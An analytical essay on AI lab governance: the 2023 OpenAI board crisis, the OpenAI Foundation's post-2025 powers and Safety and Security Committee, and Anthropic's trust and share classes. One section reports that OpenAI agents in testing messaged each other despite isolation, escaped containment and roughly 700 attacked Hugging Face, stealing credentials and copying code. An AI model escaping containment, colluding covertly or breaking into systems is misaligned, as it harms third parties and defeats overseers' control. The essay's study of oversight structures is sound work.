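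### What staff and Microsoft could withhold

No one could legally force the board to reverse the dismissal. Even after Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held three of the four remaining seats, and employees and investors could not vote them out. The three gave way because employees could leave or investors could stop funding the company.

| Group | Power to appoint or remove directors | What it could withhold |
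|---|---|---|
| Employees | None | Their work |
| Microsoft | None | Further investment and, depending on its contracts, computing it had already promised |
| Other investors | None | New money and the purchase of employees' shares |
| Humanity, the stated beneficiary | None | Nothing |

All four groups had the same legal position, but the directors could not run the company without the first two. The people the directors were supposed to serve had nothing they could withhold to put pressure on them.

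An employee who resigned alone would have risked a job and achieved almost nothing. The letter removed this problem because each person could see that hundreds of others had signed, and Microsoft's offer removed most of the remaining risk. The threat was also conditional, so signing did not require anyone to resign on Monday, and it is impossible to know how many would have left. The directors had to decide without knowing this either, and Murati told Altman during the night that the directors did not care if everyone quit.

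If Microsoft had hired OpenAI's staff, it could have carried on much of the company's work itself. It owned the computers OpenAI used and had licences to OpenAI's technology, though these did not extend to AGI. Much of Microsoft's investment took the form of computing, and Fan and Nguyen cite a report from 18 November that OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of the latest $10 billion. As early as the Sunday, Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, argued that Nadella had the decisive leverage despite having no seat on the board.

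This made it hard for the board to hold out, even if it cared nothing about money. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, since a duty to humanity doesn't require keeping one company alive, and a guardian that will never risk the company's survival is easy to threaten. But once Microsoft had offered to hire the staff, refusing to reinstate Altman would probably have moved the work to a company whose directors answer to shareholders, rather than stopped it, and left the nonprofit with little more than its charter. Reinstating him at least kept the laboratory under a board with a legal duty to the mission.

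Over the weekend, the directors considered another way out, a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it, and he said the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Fan and Nguyen question the independence of Toner and McCauley because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and is often concerned with the distant future. Those ties might equally be a reason to choose someone to represent humanity, but they also meant that employees could see the directors as members of a faction. Only earlier OpenAI directors had authorised them to represent humanity.

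Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors had been preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and a crisis could have ended the sale. It went through in February 2024, at nearly triple the valuation of less than ten months earlier. It isn't clear from the testimony how many people signed the letter for this reason. Loyalty to Altman, anger at the lack of explanation and fear for their jobs were also reasons to sign. In the letter, they accused the directors of undermining the mission and rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe.

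Staff and Microsoft overrode the board, but the evidence does not show that they overrode the interests of humanity. The directors never publicly argued that people outside the company would be worse off under Altman, and most of those who knew him best at work disagreed with them. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the episode showed business pressure could override safety concerns. More precisely, it showed that such pressure could override the board's authority in general. That is still worrying, because the same employees and the same partner could have made the same threats if the directors had acted over a dangerous model.

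Employees can use this kind of leverage for or against the interests of people outside the company. At Google, staff helped bring down an advisory council on behalf of people they thought it would harm, and OpenAI's engineers might refuse to work on something their board had approved. But a guardian body can't count on employees to take its side. The Novo Nordisk Foundation had an easier task when it replaced most of Novo Nordisk's board in 2025, because the company would have kept its patents and factories even if employees had resigned in protest.

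### Choosing the new directors

Only the old directors had the legal power to appoint their successors, so Altman needed their agreement to a new board. They used that power to keep D'Angelo on the board, keep Altman and Brockman off it at first, and obtain the investigation. Taylor was one of two people the employees had asked for, but Summers was not.

Microsoft also had a say in the discussions. Altman and Nadella rejected one arrangement D'Angelo proposed, according to Altman's messages to Murati. Nadella testified that he objected to two possible directors, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Google and Amazon, which compete with Microsoft in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board was free to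 ignore them. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Both statements may be true, but because OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing, Microsoft did not need to make demands for its preferences to be taken seriously. Its objections to Greene and Gordon concerned its competitors rather than OpenAI's mission.

Altman returned to the board in March 2024, less than four months after his dismissal, when OpenAI announced the results of the WilmerHale review. The company also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which could give future directors information that does not pass through the chief executive. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the first new directors lacked their predecessors' experience in the field. In August 2024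 the board added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety, and he became chair of its safety and security committee.

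## OpenAI's nonprofit after the 2025 restructuring

Public officials could act for humanity, the nonprofit's stated beneficiary, which could not itself put pressure on OpenAI's board as staff and Microsoft did in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to drop a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company, and they negotiated the terms on which that control continues. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation.

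### An attorney general for all of humanity

State attorneys general enforce charities' duties because a charity usually serves an indefinite group, such as the poor of a city, and no single member has a definite enough claim to sue. OpenAI's nonprofit serves about as indefinite a group as possible. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in this case means "all of humanity".

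Delaware had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because the founders incorporated it there. California's authority came from a statute on charities that do business or hold assets in the state, as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out. Attorney general supervision suits absent parties well because the state can act without first finding a person who has suffered a loss.

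But an attorney general is also a proxy, and answers to the living voters of one state. The preamble to the California agreement mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, and the first term keeps both headquarters in California. A Californian official can reasonably want these things, but they do little for someone in Lagos or someone born in 2150. If halting a dangerous model meant mass layoffs in San Francisco, the people losing their jobs could vote in the next election for attorney general, unlike most of the people at risk from the model. Ordinarily, no one can force an attorney general to bring a case, either.

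### The plan to end nonprofit control

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?*, the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company with no caps on profits. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October, after news of the planned conversion.

OpenAI published its proposal that December. The new company would "run and control" the business, and the nonprofit would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have been a rich charity with no more power over OpenAI than any other minority shareholder.

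In April 2025, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* made the main legal case against the nonprofit giving up control of OpenAI. The group, whose organisers include lawyers and a former OpenAI employee, argued that this would breach the directors' duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. It pointed out that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, which is different from building AGI. On this view, even a fair price for the nonprofit's stake could not justify the deal, because the nonprofit served its purpose through control over AGI, and grants to hospitals would not replace that control.

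OpenAI changed course on 5 May. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit would remain in control and become a significant shareholder, and that its board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI may also have wanted to prevent a takeover. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the Financial Times had reported in February that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a bid from Musk. A nonprofit that alone appoints the directors protects the current leadership from unfriendly investors, whether or not it also benefits humanity.

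The reversal did not satisfy the critics. Not For Private Gain objected in a second letter that the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would have no primary duty to the mission, so the nonprofit might control a company that could trade that mission off against profit. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen urged the two attorneys general to reject the plan altogether.

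The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI needed to convert. They could challenge the deal in court, and a long dispute would have worried investors whose funding was conditional on the conversion. The representative of future asbestos victims has similar leverage when a bankrupt company needs an injunction. In both cases the leverage is greatest before the deal closes, so much depends on what the proxy gets in writing by then.

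### What OpenAI agreed to

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025, after OpenAI had made 20 commitments to the two states. These are the main ones:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It holds these powers through special shares called Class N stock.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
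- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards or halt the release of a model, even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.
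- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets or, with narrow exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- The company must report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. The Foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a reduction in its own powers.

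If OpenAI breaks the California agreement, the attorney general can take the company to San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement alone.

These terms are much stronger than the December 2024 proposal and in several respects weaker than what OpenAI had before.

| | From 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business directly | Appoints and removes directors; approves safety and security decisions |
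| Where the mission outranks profit | All decisions | Safety and security decisions |
| AGI, once developed | The nonprofit would govern it, and Microsoft had no rights to it | No special powers for the Foundation, and Microsoft has rights to it |
| Nonprofit's financial share | Reportedly about 2 per cent, plus all profits above investors' caps | About 26 per cent at closing, plus a warrant for more |
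| Attorneys general | Enforce charity law | Enforce charity law and the 20 commitments |

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but stockholders can also remove them by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors 47 per cent. If every share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have required Microsoft's support. The other stockholders still could not choose the replacement, but the possibility of removal gives directors some reason to keep large investors content.

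Whether the public gained from the financial terms depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not published the details of the old caps, so this example assumes they would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the old nonprofit would have received very little, and the Foundation's 26 per cent would bring in $260 billion. If it paid out $10 trillion, the old nonprofit would have received about $9 trillion, and the Foundation would get $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant added. The caps were meant for a future in which AGI made one company extraordinarily rich, and they would have mattered most in that case.

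### Two boards with nearly the same members

Seven of the Foundation's eight directors at the time of the restructuring also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

This argument has some merit. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that managers told them too little, and a Foundation board that never met the company's managers might know even less. But the overlap largely defeats the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors, because if they neglected the mission, the people with the duty to dismiss them would mostly be the same people. Those who sit on both boards must serve only the mission as Foundation directors, but as company directors they must balance it against stockholders' interests on everything except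 safety and security. The California agreement addresses these differing duties by requiring annual training, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides together with outside lawyers.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company. The events of 2023 complicate his argument, since the nonprofit's directors did use their control then, and lost. However, no later board has tried anything comparable. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked what would protect the Foundation's independence.

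In a September 2026 compliance assessment, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, whose banks are also customers, to both boards. The agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide who qualifies.

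### The second separate director

The Delaware terms required the Foundation to have at least two directors outside the company's board within a year. OpenAI met this requirement on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano as a director. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join the Safety and Security Committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

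California's wording is slightly different, calling for "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had promised that a second director would "transition" to that position. Read strictly, this might have required someone already on both boards to leave the company's, whereas Christiano was new to both. The difference probably matters little, and Not For Private Gain had asked in 2025 for a newcomer with relevant expertise. But because nobody stepped down, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. The critical *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) accepts that OpenAI met the minimum but calls the remaining board overwhelmingly conflicted.

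Christiano's public statements suggest he may not be a compliant director. On the day of his appointment, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Two months later, he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent and said AI laboratories should stop their work on algorithms "right now", according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

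A director who talks like this in public is not afraid of annoying the company. The other nine members of the full Foundation board would outvote him and Kolter on anything they cared about, but the two should have much more influence on the committee, which is smaller and can act on a particular model.

### What the committee has delayed

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Altman was among its first members (OpenAI 2024) but left that September, when the board passed a resolution setting out the committee's present authority. OpenAI has not published the resolution or the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what counts as a "safety and security" decision. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee had any say over OpenAI's contract with the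 Pentagon.

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had held up others by asking for more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. This is a better record than that of the advisers at Google or Axon. Kolter described requests, though, and there is no public record of the committee ordering the company to halt a release against its wishes. It is also unclear which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or what they cost the company. A company that accepts a week's delay for more test results may still resist an order to drop a product.

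### What the committee may not have known

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the events from OpenAI's technical report and press accounts. Agents that should have been isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed testing. About 700 agents then took part in the attack, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

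The committee's best-known power, over releases, was of little use here because the attack came from models still being tested. It also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could probably have ordered the tests to stop if it had known about the earlier warning signs. No public evidence shows whether anyone told it. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

Part-time directors at a company with thousands of employees will find it difficult to know what to ask. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation had any staff to help the committee oversee the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. Taylor testified in May that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization", even though it has a right of approval over safety decisions. The Foundation can hardly blame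 the company for the shortage of staff, because the agreement entitles it to whatever people and resources it reasonably needs, and its own board makes the final decision on what those are.

### The September 2026 assessment

Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments. It judged OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It found potential breaches of three: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the promise of resources for the Foundation, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. It found that OpenAI had partly met a commitment to reduce risks to teenagers and others. The group could not determine whether the company had set up the required board committees. The deadlines for Christiano's seat and the first annual report had not yet passed.

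The group had campaigned against the restructuring, but it credited OpenAI where it found compliance, including for the committee's delays. Its weakest charge is that the Hugging Face attack casts doubt on whether directors considered only the mission. A serious containment lapse is just as consistent with incompetence, and it doesn't show that anyone weighed stockholders' profits. The eight presumptions are more worrying because they cover basic matters that outsiders can't check, such as whether the committee still has its contractual right of approval.

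OpenAI describes the structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, and the OpenAI Foundation presented Christiano's appointment as evidence that it wants people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". After the attack, OpenAI paused some training and testing. It also promised new safeguards and an update to its Preparedness Framework, the published rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It had not revised those rules since April 2025, so they did not mention the committee's power to stop a release that the rules would otherwise allow.

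### A foundation that gains when the shares rise

The Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it had $167 billion, nearly all in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, which made it the country's largest charity by estimated assets. These figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025.

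The Foundation held about $140 billion in shares at the end of 2025. If the committee delayed a model and the company's value fell by 1 per cent as a result, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on paper. That is more than the $1 billion Taylor has suggested it might give away in 2026, and about 34 times what it gave in 2025.

Foundation directors don't keep this money themselves, and the agreement forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's own, when they sit on the committee. But a director could argue that money for curing diseases also serves the mission because it benefits humanity, and the agreement does not clearly rule out that argument. Directors of a charity with good uses for money may find it harder than an investor would to notice that money is tempting them.

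The warrant adds another incentive. It gives the Foundation more shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this will favour speed over caution. The long period softens the effect, because a delay of a few months should hardly matter over 15 years. The more serious problem may be that the warrant rewards spectacular success with no matching penalty for failure, which makes gambles look better than they are.

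The law puts little pressure on the Foundation to sell shares or spend faster. Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, but Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. That status also exempts it from the limits on business holdings that made a private foundation unsuitable for Patagonia's owner.

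### The planned stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public but said it had not decided on the timing (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). In August, its finance chief told employees it would be public in 2027 or sooner. Vélez and Vince, appointed in July, brought financial experience to both boards ahead of a possible listing (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*).

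A listing would not automatically end the Foundation's control, since it could still appoint the company's directors through its Class N stock. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm in writing that these powers and the committee's contract will survive. The agreement gives some protection, because the Foundation would have to approve any change that reduced its rights and give the California attorney general advance notice. But the attorney general could stop the change only by persuading a court, within a few weeks, that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duty.

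The OpenAI Foundation's board can also give up the Class N stock, but the Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to sell its high-vote shares. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 board members are also directors of the company it controls, which might want to be free of that control.

Issuing new shares could weaken the Foundation more gradually. Not For Private Gain estimates that a funding round in March 2026 may already have cut the Foundation's stake to about 22 per cent. Suppose later issues reduced the Foundation to 15 per cent and Microsoft to 16 per cent. The other stockholders would then hold 69 per cent and would no longer need Microsoft's votes to remove directors without the Foundation's support, although organising so many investors would be hard.

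### Whether humanity's claim is easier to enforce

Musk's lawsuit tested whether a donor, rather than an attorney general, could enforce OpenAI's charitable promises. The jury found for OpenAI, which left the new structure in place. The verdict should not prevent either state from suing, since neither was a party to the case and the California agreement reserves all the attorney general's rights. The trial also revealed facts that OpenAI had not volunteered. Without a competitor's lawsuit, the public would probably not know that the committee twice asked for a delay, or that Taylor regards the Foundation as a grantmaker.

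The agreements make some duties easier for the attorneys general to enforce. Before 2025, they would have had to show that the nonprofit's directors had breached a broad duty to benefit humanity, and courts usually give directors wide discretion in pursuing such an aim. Now they can also check whether the company published its report, whether the committee's chair sits on a prohibited board, or whether the Foundation gave notice. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's likewise made the most progress with claims about specific facts.

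An attorney general could enforce the most important promise, that only the mission counts in safety decisions, only by proving what the directors were thinking. A director who wants to release a risky model can sincerely believe that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful competitors. The rule would help most if someone had written down a financial reason for the decision, which well-advised directors seldom do.

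Outside safety and security, humanity's position is weaker. The company's directors may now balance the mission against profit when they decide about lobbying, pricing or who should control AGI, whereas the old nonprofit's directors had to put the mission first. The Foundation is also less likely than the old board to challenge the company on its own initiative. The four people who dismissed Altman in 2023 owed duties only to the nonprofit's mission, while most of their successors also owe duties to the company's stockholders.

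On balance, the Foundation represents humanity on fewer matters than the old nonprofit did, but the state can enforce what remains more easily if it finds out about problems in time. California's attorney general can expect to meet senior OpenAI managers once a quarter, or more often if necessary. OpenAI's agents began exchanging messages on 12 May and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, so the whole episode could have fallen between two quarterly meetings.

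## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of its directors through a single share that never pays a dividend. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, owns roughly a quarter of the company it oversees and grows richer when the shares rise. Just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a majority of the votes on most matters other than the trust's election of directors. These arrangements protect the trust well against investors but do much less to make it independent of the founders.

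### The 2023 design

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it started from an argument similar to Stone's about the polluted river. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but members of the public usually cannot make it pay for the harm it does them. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large effects of this kind, from economic disruption to threats to humanity. Because it was a public benefit corporation, its directors could already weigh these effects against profit. But only stockholders could elect, remove or sue the directors, so the directors had little incentive to consider the public. Anthropic therefore created the trust as "a different kind of stockholder".

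The trust originated in Anthropic's early investment documents from 2021, which provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, the company had corporate lawyers and law professors look for weaknesses in the plan. The result was a purpose trust under Delaware law, the same kind of trust that holds Patagonia's votes. Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five after a year-long search.

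Anthropic amended its charter to give the trust a special class of stock, Class T, with the right to elect and remove some directors. That number would rise as time passed and the company raised more money, and would reach a majority within four years. At the same time, newer investors got one board seat of their own.

The company must also notify the trust before taking certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The notice requirement does not let the trust veto these steps. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as able to block important decisions, but it would have to do this mainly through the directors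 it elects. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus explicitly states that the trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can itself halt a model's release.

Anthropic expected the trustees to focus on extreme events. For example, they could make sure the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor might reach the market first. Anthropic did not want the trustees involved in ordinary business, where it thought profit and public benefit seldom conflicted.

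### A slow route to a majority

In 2024 the trust could elect one of the five directors. That number was due to rise to two in July and three in November, according to an update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post first published on the website AI Lab Watch.

The trust was slow to use these rights. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critic's commentary on an earlier version of the charter, pointed out that nobody had filled the seat of a director who had left. Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, joined the board in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined later. Anthropic did not say who had appointed him, but loops concluded by elimination that the trust had.

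On 14 April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, to Anthropic's board. Anthropic stressed that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry. It also announced that the trust's appointees now held a majority of board seats. This came about 17 months after the 2024 timetable first allowed a majority, and about 17 months before September 2027, which Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, takes to be the deadline the company promised.

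The trust-appointed majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, leaving three trust-appointed directors on a board of six. By 7 October the trust had not replaced him. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares, states that the trust's directors will be a majority of the board's "authorized members", a count that includes empty seats.

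### Three votes against three

In October 2026, loops described a board with seven seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the trust, which had filled three with Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. The chief executive could break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

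| Situation | Trust-elected directors in favour of delay | Others against delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven seats filled, groups disagree | 4 | 3 | The board delays the model |
| One trust seat empty, groups disagree | 3 | 3 | The chief executive decides |
| All seven seats filled, one trust-elected director joins the others | 3 | 4 | The company releases the model |

If the three trust-elected directors voted to delay a risky model and the other three, including Dario Amodei, voted to release it, Amodei would break the tie in favour of release. A fourth trust-elected director who voted for delay would reverse the result.

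The chief executive probably could not have broken the tie in a vote on his own dismissal, because he would have had an obvious conflict of interest. But a tied motion normally fails, so he would have kept his job anyway.

Only the trust could fill the empty seat, and it could have done so at any time. But finding a director during a dispute is harder than already having one, and a new director would have had to vote on a matter the other six had followed for months. The vacancy helped Anthropic's chief executive, unlike the vacancies at OpenAI in 2023, which had helped the directors who wanted to restrain the chief executive.

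Even a full board would not guarantee that the trust gets the decisions it wants. The four directors it elects don't have to vote as it wishes, and if one of them agrees with management, the trust loses its majority.

### From alignment research to economics and physics

The first five trustees came mostly from policy and charity work. Jason Matheny ran RAND, a policy research organisation. Kanika Bahl and Neil Buddy Shah led global health and development charities, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity associated with effective altruism. Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was the only one best known for his research on AI alignment.

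By late October 2026, Shah, the chair, was the only one of the five who remained. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the American government on security. The fifth trustee position was vacant, as was one of the trust's seats on the company's board.

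In the prospectus, Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. None of the four trustees made a career in it, and neither did the three directors the trust had appointed. Choosing people like Bernanke makes sense because AI is already affecting jobs and international security, and he has dealt with a crisis in which private companies' mistakes threatened everyone else. When Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment in July, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. But trustees without technical training must rely on other people to tell them whether the company's safety tests are good enough.

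The trustees also change quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, had joined the trust. By late October he was no longer a trustee, so he served about nine months at most. A trustee who leaves that soon has little time to learn how the company works. One-year terms also make it easy for the other trustees to drop a colleague they find difficult by not re-electing them, although there is no sign that this has happened.

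### Five classes of shares

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the co-founders would receive extra votes for the first time. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, divides ownership and control among five classes of stock.

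| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of general votes while Class F exists | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of general votes | None |
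| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors, with no general votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Class F and Class T each consist of a single share, and their powers apply to different votes. The trust alone chooses most of the directors through Class T. The founders' share, Class F, carries the deciding vote on the remaining board seats and on general matters put to shareholders.

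The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general votes but own only about a tenth of the company. According to Lichtenberg, each has about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion between them. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into a fund for charitable and other public purposes, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding, which would reduce the founders' combined stake to about 2 per cent but leave their share of the general votes unchanged. Issuing more shares to the public does not dilute their share of the votes either.

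If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained members of the founders' company for 90 days.

The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. According to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once Class F is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. Companies have often used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers.

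Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its share sale had closed, a day after trading began on the Nasdaq exchange. The company and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares. Anthropic itself received about $118 billion in total, before fees.

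### Who can change or remove the trust

The original rules allowed for three kinds of amendment, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by lawyers who had worked on the design:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
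- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The lawyers described the stockholders' power to act alone as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The supermajority the stockholders needed would grow over time. Anthropic reasoned that an untested design would probably contain mistakes, so someone had to be able to correct it. It also thought that undoing the design should become harder as the technology grew more powerful.

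Critics of the trust focused on this failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. The objection is serious because trustees who know that investors can abolish the trust have reason to avoid provoking them, even if investors never vote to do so.

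In October 2026 loops read the company's latest charter and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Any way of overriding the trustees would therefore have to be in the separate trust agreement, which the company had not published. The charter also mentioned an unpublished voting agreement to which the trust seemed to be a party. Loops thought it might restrict how the trust chose directors.

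Founder control affects who could use a stockholder failsafe to remove the trust. If the failsafe still exists and requires 75 per cent of general votes, public investors could not reach that threshold alone, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9 per cent. The founders would start with 50.1 per cent and need another 24.9 points, about half of the Class A vote, and they own some of those shares themselves. The real threshold may be higher, and the votes may be counted differently. But under any rule based on general votes, removing the trust would now require the founders' support and that of only some public investors.

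The new structure may also allow the founders and employees together to amend or dissolve the trust, though this is unconfirmed. Anthropic created Class E for employees and gave it votes only on certain limited matters, which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Those matters could plausibly include changes to the trust, but the front page of the prospectus does not list them.

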